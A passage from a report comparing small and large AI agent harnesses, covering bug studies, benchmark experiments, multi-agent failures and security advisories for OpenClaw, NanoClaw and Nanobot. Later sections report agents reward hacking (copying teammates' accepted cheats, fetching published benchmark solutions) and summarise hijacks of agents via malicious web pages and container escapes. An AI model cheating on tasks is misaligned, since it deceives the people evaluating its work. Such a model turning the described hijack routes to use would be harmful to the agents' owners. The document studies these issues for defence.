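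Among 273 bugs with enough detail to identify a trigger, Zhang and colleagues found that 92% involved the way users had configured some element, most often the model or a tool. Some bugs appeared only with a particular pairing of model and connecting code. AutoGen, which supports many kinds of model, had 28 of the 48 bugs caused by a mismatch with a model or its service. In one, a Gemini model responded only to the last of several system messages, and the developers fixed it by merging the messages into one. A harness that supports one model and has few settings has fewer combinations that can go wrong.

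But even a small harness has to connect to the model, and a defect in that connection can be as small as one word in a prompt. In SmolAgents, a manager agent failed to delegate work because its prompt called a parameter "request" when the code expected "task". Developers also added tests to only 47% of their fixes in model integration, compared with 66% in orchestration.

Other bugs come from missing code. Of the 409 bugs, 51 came from a case that the framework didn't handle, which was the most common specific programming mistake. Another 17 came from a missing check, such as whether a value existed before the code used it. Together these make up a sixth of the sample. AutoGen, for instance, gave PowerShell scripts the wrong file extension, so its code runner rejected them. Fixing such a bug usually makes the program longer. A shorter harness may have the same gap, unnoticed because none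 of its users has needed that case yet.

Monitoring can also cause bugs. Zhu and colleagues attributed 3.8% of their sampled reports to logging or tracing that failed or interrupted the main workflow, for example because of a network certificate problem. In reliability theory terms, the developers had put the monitor in series with the workflow.

The feature requests help explain why frameworks grow. The most common were for more flexible ways to organize tasks and agents (19%), better support for development and deployment (17%), compatibility with more models (16%) and more or better tools (10%). Each new model a framework supports adds another boundary of the kind where bugs are concentrated.

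The studies report very different proportions of crashes. Crashes make up 54% of the bugs that Zhang and colleagues studied and 61% of the Stack Overflow posts, but only 5.5% of the reports that Zhu and colleagues sampled, where 76% are "incorrect functionality". Two of these studies cover nearly the same frameworks, so differences in the software are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. Zhang and colleagues counted any bug in which the framework threw an error, while Zhu and colleagues counted only those in which the program stopped or couldn't do its main job. Zhang and colleagues also included only fixed bugs, and bugs that produce an error message are easier to find and fix. The proportion of silent failures in agent frameworks is therefore uncertain.

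### Why bug counts can't rank frameworks

Between January 2023 and March 2026, users and developers opened 9,019 issues of all kinds on LangChain's GitHub page, 2,942 on AutoGen's and 907 on MetaGPT's, according to Zhu and colleagues. This doesn't make LangChain ten times worse than MetaGPT. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = runs × failures per run × share of failures reported

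A framework can have twice as many failure reports as another but fail a tenth as often. In a hypothetical example, the first framework runs ten million times, fails once in 1,000 runs, and has 1% of its failures reported, which produces 100 reports. The second runs 100,000 times, fails once in 100 runs, and has 5% of its failures reported, which produces 50.

None of the three studies gives the number of runs or the share of failures that were reported. Zhu and colleagues state that issue reports don't show how often bugs occur, because heavy use and visible symptoms inflate the counts for some categories while private deployments hide others.

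Reporting habits also change over time. Islam and colleagues found that posts about agent bugs peaked in 2023 and were fewer in 2024 and 2025. They suggest that agents may have become easier to build, or that developers may have started asking ChatGPT instead of posting.

Sampling can reverse a ranking of frameworks by bug count. The 409 bugs include 146 from AutoGen and 88 from LangChain, but Zhang and colleagues started with 183 candidate reports for AutoGen and 419 for LangChain. They randomly sampled 100 of the LangChain reports so that one framework wouldn't dominate. If the other LangChain reports had passed their checks at the same rate, LangChain would have had about 370 bugs, more than twice as many as AutoGen.

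The same researchers showed that a framework can have a bug that nobody has reported. They took 35 bugs, each from one framework, and looked for them in the others. Sixteen turned up elsewhere in some form. In 11 cases they found no existing report of an equivalent bug, but made the other framework fail by adapting the code that triggered the original. Maintainers or other contributors acknowledged all 11 reports, although maintainers treated some of the behaviour as a design limitation.

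Dividing bugs by lines of code wouldn't solve the problem, because different parts of the code do such different jobs. Barbaste and colleagues found that about three-fifths of the source code of OpenCode, a popular coding agent, consists of its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and a kit for outside developers. Adding another interface could lower the number of bugs per line without making the agent's work more reliable.

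### What the extra harness code does

The study of eleven coding agents has examples that show how much code can go into permissions, recovery and context handling, but it doesn't count lines by function.

Handling permissions can take more code than an entire small agent. Hermes has a 3,200-line module for approving commands, slightly longer than the whole of Cohen's NanoClaw. It undoes tricks that could disguise a command, then checks the command against 47 dangerous patterns. It also blocks twelve kinds of command, such as wiping a disk, even if the user has turned approvals off. Codex and Gemini CLI each have a sandbox that works on Linux, macOS and Windows, and Barbaste and colleagues say built-in sandboxing takes many thousands of lines. Pi's example extension, which asks for confirmation before a few dangerous commands, is only about 80 lines, so it is much easier to review but covers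 far less.

Recovery code handles the kinds of problems that are common in the bug reports. Pi's main loop has only about 790 lines, yet the harness recognizes around 40 patterns of temporary error and retries after them. If the model's reply is cut off at the length limit, Pi does not run any tool call in it, because an incomplete command can look valid. OpenHands checks for five ways an agent can get stuck, such as repeating an action that keeps producing an error. Hermes can reopen a turn if the model changed code and tried to finish without checking that it works.

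Even mini-SWE-agent now has some of this, with recently added caps on running time and malformed replies. Before those caps, a model that kept making formatting errors could continue until it hit the step or cost limit.

**Context handling** keeps a long conversation within what the model can read. Seven of the eleven harnesses have a model summarize the conversation when it nears a set length. Gemini CLI starts when the conversation fills half the available space, keeps the most recent 30% word for word, and uses a series of further components to shorten the rest. Mini-SWE-agent keeps everything, which makes a run easy to reproduce, but a task can last only until the conversation reaches the model's limit.

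The study's clearest example of successful pruning is OpenHands, whose developers cut ten interchangeable ways of condensing a conversation to three. Barbaste and colleagues infer that most of the specialized versions had proved unnecessary. The developers kept the function itself and gave it a new use. When a conversation exceeds the model's limit, OpenHands now condenses it and continues instead of crashing.

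## Experiments comparing small and large harnesses

In 2026, several teams compared harnesses by giving the same model the same tasks in two of them and counting the successes. Bug reports don't allow such a ranking because nobody knows the total number of runs they came from. On average, models completed about as many coding tasks in a very small harness as in a very large one. But some models did much worse in one particular harness, often because it lacked a part they needed or had one that interfered with their work.

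### Swapping the harness and rerunning it

An agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next with nothing changed, because the model's output is partly random. A difference in results between two harnesses therefore means little without knowing how much two runs of the same harness differ. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) made this comparison by running seven models in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), then rerunning every model in at least one harness.

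With every call, Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of system prompt and tool definitions, OpenCode sends 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent sends 800. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest, and four also attempted a larger set of 445. The table gives the percentage of the larger set that each model solved with each harness, with two figures where Liu and Han ran a combination twice.

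| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5, 70.3 | 66.6 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3 | 70.1 | 78.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7, 80.9 | 82.9, 84.3 | 82.7, 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.1 | 93.4 | 95.1 |

Averaged over the four models, Claude Code was 0.2 percentage points ahead of mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.9 points behind to 1.2 ahead. For any single model, the data rule out only a difference of more than 5 points. This supports the suggestion by mini-SWE-agent's makers that a far smaller harness can work nearly as well, but it doesn't show that the smaller harness fails less.

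Liu and Han also counted flips, the tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness flipped a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness. Swapping the model flipped 26%.

Scores change less than individual outcomes because flips in opposite directions cancel out. If 33 of 445 tasks flip, 18 in favour of one harness and 15 in favour of the other, the scores differ by only three tasks, or 0.7 points. Small tests can reliably detect only large differences. Two runs on 45 tasks disagree on about six of them. Even if all six favoured the same harness, a gap of 13 points, the result would barely pass the usual 5% test for significance, because two equally good harnesses would produce such a one-sided split about 3% of the time (2 × ½<sup>6</sup>).

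A single run can mislead even on a larger test set. In their first runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other on the larger set. In the second runs, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. When both runs were combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Some earlier studies reported much larger gaps, including one of 27.4 points among five harnesses using the same model. Liu and Han point out that one harness in that study scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Part of the gap may therefore reflect how well the researchers connected each harness to the benchmark.

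Size alone also made little difference in other comparisons. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a Berkeley study of seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi. The choice of harness changed pass rates by only a few points. Runta's *Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1* tested 22 harness configurations with five models on 62 terminal tasks, four times each. Averaged over the models, pass rates ranged from 50.6% to 61.9%. The four harnesses with the best combinations of cost and success included both Pi and Codex, although Codex has at least ten times as much code as Pi.

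*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) came closer to testing Anthropic's warning about frameworks. It compared vendors' own harnesses with deepagents, which is built on the LangGraph framework, on 80 tasks that were private or too recent for the models to have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. The framework seems to have cost more per solved task, but there was no clear sign that it caused more failures. However, 80 tasks are too few to rule out a difference of several points.

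The average for Opus also combines opposite results on two kinds of task. Anthropic's harness was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks from real code bases but 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

### Cost

A harness can also waste money without failing. Liu and Han found that, with the model GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost more than three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. But with Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

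The smallest harness doesn't always use the fewest tokens. Token use also depends on the number of calls, because each one resends the conversation. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent needed 141 calls per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code. Mini-SWE-agent also trims nothing from the conversation, so it used the most tokens of the three harnesses despite having the shortest instructions.

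### Models that fail in one harness

OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set, too large a gap to dismiss as rerun noise. The likely cause is that OpenCode lacks a small piece of recovery code. Every harness in the study limited the length of a single reply. When Qwen hit that limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its attempts ended at the limit, 33 of them in failure. Raising OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks increased its successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which fits this explanation but could still be chance.

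With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, giving OpenCode an average lead of 14 percentage points. On the larger set, the two were less than 2 points apart. OpenCode ranked last of the three harnesses with Qwen but first with DeepSeek on the hard tasks.

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports even larger differences. It tests five models in four harnesses, along with Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. One of its benchmarks is Terminal-Bench 4, a set of 63 difficult command-line tasks, each with an eight-hour time limit. The table shows the percentage of these tasks that each of three models solved.

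| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Vendor's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57 | 35 | 30 | 41 | 49 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 52 | 60 | 54 | 56 |
| Kimi K3 | 11 | 17 | 11 | 29 | not tested |

Pi, the smallest of the packaged harnesses here, was the best of them for GPT and the worst for Claude. Each score comes from one run per task, so gaps of a few points mean little. But Claude solved 17 fewer tasks in Pi than in OpenHands. If reruns change about 13% of outcomes here too, that would affect only eight tasks, which wouldn't explain the whole gap even if every change lowered Pi's score.

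The run logs show several possible reasons for such gaps. One is that Pi, unlike the other harnesses, puts no time limit on a shell command unless the model sets one. GPT usually set one, but in 34 runs across two benchmarks, the agent kept waiting for a command that never finished, and the model received no error message to react to.

The stuck-agent detector in OpenHands ends a run after several identical failures. It ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi kept requesting a file edit without supplying the new text. On one task, Kimi had finished its design but written no code when it made the same malformed request four times and OpenHands ended the run. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen. In reliability terms, the detector is in series with the task, so a mistaken stop makes the run fail. Some of the 55 runs would have failed anyway, but the detector removed the chance to recover.

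openJiuwen handled cut-off replies as Claude Code did, by asking the model to continue. It resumed 100 runs in this way, and 48 of them went on to earn at least partial credit. Pi ends the run instead.

Li and colleagues also looked closely at 192 responses to errors and found that models started 180 of them without prompting from the harness. A harness therefore helps most by returning a clear error message and letting the model carry on. That can take very little code, but a harness that doesn't do this can lose a whole run.

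### What each part prevents

Harnesses differ in dozens of ways, so comparing whole harnesses rarely shows which part caused a difference in results. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness with three parts they could switch on and off without changing the main loop. They tested 176 combinations of settings, models and benchmarks.

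The first part was a written plan, which the model updates and the harness shows to the model at every step. The second was a set of ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files, which the model could use alongside the shell. The third was context management, which shortens the conversation when it is close to exceeding the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once).

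The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Verified, with the average cost per task in brackets. Three of the models belong to the Nemotron-3 family and differ mainly in size, from 30 billion to 550 billion parameters.

| Model | All three parts | No plan | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% ($0.09) | 13.6% ($0.02) | 10.2% ($0.03) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% ($0.34) | 46.6% ($0.25) | 42.4% ($0.35) |
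| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% ($2.33) | 67.8% ($3.31) | 69.4% ($1.11) |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% ($3.14) | 69.0% ($4.65) | 45.4% ($1.72) |

Removing the plan tests Zechner's claim that a to-do list creates more ways to go wrong. The weakest model went wrong more often without a plan, ending 69% of its runs before editing any file, compared with 28% with one. The two strongest models did slightly better on this benchmark without the plan, though the difference could be due to chance. Their costs rose by more than 40%, mostly because they ran more checks after making an edit.

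**Ready-made tools** prevent a different failure. The weakest model had learned to call such tools in training and kept calling them when it had only a shell. On an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after it called missing tools. With only a shell, Mistral finished a third of its SWE-bench runs without editing a file, compared with about 1% when it had the tools. The largest Nemotron model needed neither form of help. Without them, it combined several operations into one command and solved slightly more tasks at half the cost.

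Model strength doesn't fully explain these results, since Mistral and the largest Nemotron did equally well with all three parts, but removing the tools had opposite effects on them. Mistral's result also depended on the type of task. On the terminal tasks, where it already used the shell for most actions, it scored 44% with the shell alone and 37% with the tools.

Removing the tools also removed some checks. The harness's editing tool blocks edits to files the model hasn't read, and checks Python files for syntax errors after editing them. The shell does neither, so the experiment can't separate the value of the tools from the value of their checks.

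Context management keeps a run from ending when the conversation outgrows the model's context window. With a 32,000-token window and no management, 79% of SWE-bench runs ended this way, and adding management raised success by an average of 36 points. With a 128,000-token window, only 9% did, and the gain fell to about 3 points. The smaller gain fits a result from Liu and Han, who gave models larger windows. In one set of 45 attempts, mini-SWE-agent ran out of context in 11, but most of those were on tasks that the other harnesses also failed.

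Fan and colleagues added a way for the model to retrieve text that the harness had trimmed. No model used it in 36 of the 64 settings that offered it, and it didn't improve success. This result supports the minimalists' argument that a feature can sound sensible and still be of little use.

These results come from one run per setting. The largest effects, of 10 points or more, are well beyond the usual differences between reruns. The 3.6-point gain for the largest Nemotron model without tools was statistically significant, but it could still shrink with more runs. OpenCode's lead in Liu and Han's second run was also significant, and it shrank when they included the first run.

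### Trimming a crowded conversation

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, ran a similar test of context management, combined with two other additions. In the plain version of Lewis's harness, the conversation grew until it filled the window, and then the run stopped. The fuller version worked as follows:

1. Once the conversation filled half the window, the harness shortened old command outputs, keeping the beginning and end of each. The newest four stayed complete, and the older an output was, the less of it remained. In one run, the model saw 512 characters of an output that had originally been 26,684.
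2. A detector looked for repeated failures and for long stretches of reading without an edit. When it found one, it told the model to try something else.
3. Fixed rules corrected a few predictable problems with commands, such as a test command in the wrong form.

With a context window of 20,480 tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 43 of 169 tasks using the simpler version of the harness and 72 using the fuller version. On 316 tasks from a harder benchmark, with a somewhat larger window, it solved 31 with the simpler version and 72 with the fuller one. With a window of 262,144 tokens, it solved similar numbers of tasks with either version on both benchmarks. The fuller version also helped three other models in the small window, without retuning.

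Trimming probably accounts for much of the gain, because it addresses the failure that stopped the plain version. But Lewis tested all three additions together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Unlike the detector in OpenHands, the experiment's detector interrupts the agent with advice and lets it continue, so a false alarm wastes a little text instead of ending the run.

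Before testing the additions, Lewis compared the plain version with mini-SWE-agent on 500 tasks, using GPT-5.5. The two had different outcomes on 12.4% of the tasks, close to the flip rate that Liu and Han found between reruns.

### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Harnesses usually grow over time, so a harness can also be compared with its own later, larger versions. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 successive releases of the coding agent Qwen Code with the same model on the same 50 tasks. The code base grew substantially across these releases, and token and tool use nearly doubled, but success rates didn't improve significantly.

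Fifty tasks are too few to detect small changes between two releases, and even across 35 releases a slow gain of a few points could go unnoticed. The result is stronger evidence that enlarging the harness raised costs than that it had no benefit. Releases with more new features tended to have higher success rates (a correlation of 0.44), so some additions may have helped while other changes cancelled the benefit.

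Changes to context management and to the code that communicates with the model were most often associated with lower quality. Both control what the model sees. Zhang and colleagues also found that, in agent frameworks, the code that communicates with the model had the most bugs. Changes to security components were consistently harmless or neutral, so work on security doesn't seem to have made the agent worse at its tasks in this project.

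The researchers traced drops in quality to particular changes, all of which had passed the project's automated tests. Those tests checked whether the code worked as written, but nobody had tested how the model would behave with it. These problems would not have shown up in defect counts either.

### Leaving more decisions to the model

*Freehand* (Zeng, Zhao et al., December 2026) presents the strongest experimental case yet for a small harness. It draws on the "bitter lesson" of AI research, which is that building knowledge into a system by hand helps at first, but general methods eventually do better. The Freehand harness has a prompt of about 200 words and a single shell tool. The model decides how long each command may run and edits its own conversation history. A meter shows the model how much context, money and time it has used.

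The *Freehand* paper reports that Freehand outscored the vendor's own harness (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI) in all 11 combinations of frontier model and benchmark, by an average of 5.1 points and at 49% lower cost. With less capable models, the vendors' harnesses scored higher, by 5 to 7 points according to *FreeHand Agent Harness Explained* (alokrm, 2026).

If Freehand were no better than its rivals, it would have a one-in-2,048 chance of winning 11 independent comparisons, so luck is an unlikely explanation. A more serious concern is that Freehand's developers also chose the tests, while the vendors had built their harnesses for many other purposes. Liu and Han also found no comparable advantage for mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 5.5.

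The two results may be compatible. Freehand's advantage may come from letting the model make decisions and giving it the information to make them well, rather than from having little code. Freehand also beat a shell-only harness that had a fixed workflow and fixed time limits. Unlike Freehand, mini-SWE-agent has no meter and doesn't let the model edit its history.

A small test by the company Workloft illustrates this. *The harness that decides least wins* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) compared a harness that had a fixed workflow and a 20-second limit on commands with a minimal one in the style of Freehand. One task included a build that took 35 seconds. The first harness passed it in one attempt out of four, after the model had spent eight to ten turns trying to work around the limit. The minimal harness passed it every time. Both harnesses passed all the other tasks. The minimal harness also did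 better with Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, so the test didn't reproduce the reversal, but the tasks may have been too easy to show one.

The component tests above and data from Ramp, a software company, are better evidence for the reversal. Ramp ran models on coding tasks both in their vendors' harnesses and with only a shell. micjm's *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (2026) picked out the models with the largest and smallest losses.

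| Model | General capability score | Vendor's harness | Shell only | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |

The two strongest models in the table lost almost nothing or gained, while the two weakest lost 9 to 10 points. But Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have nearly the same capability score, and only one had a substantial drop. These are the extreme cases, so they exaggerate how much harnesses matter for a typical model.

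Checks can reduce failures for one model but not for another. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026) describes an experiment by Naresh Jain, who had agents build a web service ten times with detailed specifications and automatic tests and ten times without them. A cheaper model succeeded in three of ten attempts without them and in all ten with them. GPT-6 Sol succeeded every time either way, but used about ten times as many tokens with the added material. Anthropic has also removed parts of its harnesses as newer models stopped needing them.

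Even the best models can score differently depending on their setup. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in interactive environments. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the result (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). The model achieved that score with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

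Astra is one of the strongest models available, and the gap of almost 30 points between its two scores is far larger than any Liu and Han measured. The gap is also large enough to affect rankings. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard setup, which is above Astra's standard score but below its adapted one. The Astra scores don't show whether the adapted setup had more parts or fewer, but it suited the model better, so a generic small harness may not bring out what a strong model can do.

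### Adding more agents

A system can also grow by adding agents, each with its own conversation and instructions. This raises separate problems, because one agent's mistake can become another agent's input.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four ways of organizing a team, across 180 configurations. Teams whose agents worked independently, with the system merely combining their results, amplified errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent. With a coordinator to assign the work and review the results, teams amplified errors 4.4 times. The coordinator is an extra part, but removing it would have made the team less reliable. Because both kinds of team amplified errors, the results also favor using a single agent when one can do the task.

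Whether a team was worthwhile depended on the task. A coordinated team did 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could investigate different questions at the same time. On tasks where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Splitting up such a task adds handovers without letting the agents work in parallel.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined records of failed runs and sorted the causes into 14 types, a scheme known as MAST. The types fall into three groups:

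- flaws in the system's design, such as unclear instructions or an agent that doesn't know when to stop;
- breakdowns between agents, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent's advice;
- poor checking of the finished work.

Breakdowns between agents made up about a third of the failures in MAST. A single agent would avoid these, but it can still have unclear instructions or fail to check its work. The checking failures include systems that stopped too early or checked only superficially, so some of them needed more checking. MAST covers only systems with several agents, so it can't show how often a single agent would have failed on the same tasks.

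Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. The experiments used six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

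These failures share a cause, so multiplying the rates at which agents cheat alone would greatly underestimate the risk of several cheating together. Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection, so a checker that blocks bad work may not stop other agents from copying it. Keeping agents from seeing each other's attempts might work better, and a single agent has no teammates to copy. Of the kinds of simplicity in these experiments, having fewer agents is most clearly connected to less misconduct.

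### Task success and harm

Most of the other experiments measured only whether the agent completed its task, so they can't show whether a small harness is safer. Several also removed the differences that would matter most for safety. Arjmandi switched off the vendors' approval and sandboxing layers and gave every run its own isolated virtual machine instead. Fan and colleagues kept the permission checks the same in every setting. These choices made the comparisons fair, but they also prevented the experiments from measuring the value of those safeguards.

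According to VibeTested's *Freehand (Microsoft)* (2026), Freehand's instructions warn that it has no sandbox and never asks for approval, so commands run with the user's own permissions. A benchmark's success rate doesn't account for this risk. If Freehand deleted a user's files in one run out of 1,000 but solved 5% more tasks than another harness, it would still have the higher score.

When Liu and Han first ran the DeepSeek and Qwen models with web access, 71% of the attempts fetched the published solution from GitHub. They discarded those runs, which would have inflated the scores, and cut off the network. This restriction, enforced outside the agent, solved the problem for every harness. Runta's audits flagged 216 of 27,280 attempts for reward hacking, mostly online lookups, and gave them a score of zero.

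Cheating rates also vary widely between models. In tests that the security startup Gray Swan (2026) ran and published in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

These figures compare models, so they don't show how a larger or smaller harness would have changed the results. But the gap between models is so large that even a harness that prevented half of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating would leave its rate at 31%, almost 40 times Astra's. A developer who switched to a simpler harness and a newer model at the same time could easily credit the harness with an improvement that came from the model.

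Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on the model. The illustrative monitor from the section on reliability theory catches 80% of bad actions and wrongly blocks 1% of good ones. If those rates applied to whole runs, the monitor would be worthwhile at Astra's rate of cheating if an undetected cheat were at least 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful block. At Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate, it would be worthwhile even if a wrongful block were 100 times as bad as a cheat. Models may cheat less in everyday work than in Gray Swan's scenarios, in which case a cheat might have to be worse, relative to a wrongful block, to justify the monitor. Still, a developer who removes a check because it was unnecessary with one model should test again before changing models.

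## Security records of small and large agent frameworks

Staged attacks and lists of known vulnerabilities are better evidence about security than experiments on task success, which barely measure it. In both, small assistants look safer than OpenClaw, the best-known large one. But much of their advantage comes from isolation, which limits what an agent can reach and usually requires extra code. Some small assistants have also had very serious flaws.

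### OpenClaw and NanoClaw

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that takes requests through WhatsApp, Telegram and other messaging apps and carries them out on its owner's computer. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project. By March 2026 it was the most-starred software project on GitHub, according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026). NanoClaw, Cohen's much smaller alternative, had appeared by mid-February.

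The table's February line counts and defaults come from Cohen, who is not a neutral source on a rival. The later counts come from NanoClaw's website, which is undated but evidently more recent. A container is an environment that the operating system separates from the rest of the computer.

| | OpenClaw | NanoClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code, February 2026 | about 400,000 | about 3,000 |
| Lines of code, later count | 434,453 | about 29,300 |
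| Outside packages used directly | 70 | 12 |
| Where an agent runs by default | directly on the owner's computer | in its own container |
| What it can reach by default | whatever the owner's account can | folders the owner has shared with it |
| Several agents | share one container, if the owner turns containers on | one container each |

OpenClaw had about 130 times as much code as NanoClaw in the first count and 15 times as much in the second. The two counts may not cover the same files, but NanoClaw seems to have grown a lot, even though Cohen wrote in February that the project accepted only fixes and simplifications. The website still gives "an afternoon" as the time needed to understand the code. To read it all in five hours, a person would have to get through almost 100 lines a minute, compared with ten for the February version.

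The two frameworks differ in their default security settings as well as their size. OpenClaw's sandbox is optional, and Cohen says most users never turn it on. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, added a sandbox for untrusted code that is also off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. NanoClaw creates a fresh container for each run and then destroys it. By default, it blocks sharing of folders that hold passwords and keys, and it keeps the list of permitted folders where the agent can't edit it.

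### Where their vulnerabilities are

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 security advisories (published notices of vulnerabilities) filed against OpenClaw in the 75 days to 15 April 2026.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which connects the other parts and checks who may use them | 121 | 26% |
| Connections to messaging apps | 119 | 25% |
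| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | 16% |
| Passing the model's requests to tools | 69 | 15% |
| Container boundary | 39 | 8% |
| Plugins and skills (add-ons) | 28 | 6% |
| Everything else | 17 | 4% |

Messaging connections are the best argument here for less code. OpenClaw supports 15 messaging platforms, and each connection has its own code for deciding whose messages to accept. Many shared the same flaw, which was to identify a sender by something the sender could change. NanoClaw owners install only the connections they need, which avoids the dormant code Cohen warns about.

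Isolation matters more for the command rules. OpenClaw checks a command's text to decide whether it is safe, and researchers repeatedly found ways to write forbidden commands that the rules didn't recognize. A container makes such mistakes less harmful because it limits what any command can reach, however it is worded. People running OpenClaw can get some of this protection by turning on the sandbox, without removing any code.

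Containers also need code to move files and messages in and out, and that code can have flaws. OpenClaw has 39 advisories for such flaws, and NanoClaw has had at least two. NVD's *CVE-2026-7875 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes the first, in which NanoClaw's code for handling attachments let a hijacked agent read files outside its container and, in some cases, delete them. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Seven weeks later, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-56692* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, recorded another attachment-handling flaw, which scored 6.8.

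In February, Cohen had written of the container boundary that "the agent can't escape it regardless of configuration". The container software worked as intended in both cases, but NanoClaw's own code fetched files for the agent from outside the container. Both mistakes were in code that the owner was supposed to be able to check in an afternoon. Keeping the code short didn't prevent the mistakes, though it may have helped somebody find them.

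A container also can't protect what the owner puts inside it. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports an attack that took over agents, including NanoClaw's. In a reply printed in the paper, the project said this was not a vulnerability in its design, which assumes that anyone who controls an agent can steal all the data the agent can access. An attacker who takes over a NanoClaw agent could therefore steal the contents of a mailbox the owner shares with it, even if the container works perfectly.

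### A maximum severity score for a small assistant

Nanobot is a deliberately lightweight assistant written in Python. Its core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, 2026). In February 2026, a flaw in the component that connects it to WhatsApp received the highest possible severity score, 10.0 (INCIBE, *CVE-2026-2577*, 2026). By default, this component accepted connections from the whole network without a password, so anyone who could reach it could read the owner's WhatsApp messages and send messages as the owner.

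The developers' first fix limited connections to the owner's computer and added a secret token, but left the token check off by default. A web page open in the owner's browser can also connect from that computer, so any site the owner visited could still take over the WhatsApp session. NVD published this second flaw in April as CVE-2026-35589, and version 0.1.5 fixed it.

Following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would have prevented both flaws. The original problem was a missing check, so fixing it required more code, and the added check still didn't protect owners who kept the default setting.

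Larger systems have had similar flaws. Li, Shu and colleagues describe one, with a score of 8.8, that let a malicious web page take over OpenClaw through its gateway. Waqas (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents*, reported a network configuration flaw in NemoClaw, a wrapper that NVIDIA built to make OpenClaw safer. The flaw let malicious websites reach the server that runs the agent's model and plant lasting instructions in the agent. A wrong network setting can be a single line, so a short program can contain one too.

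### Why advisory counts mislead

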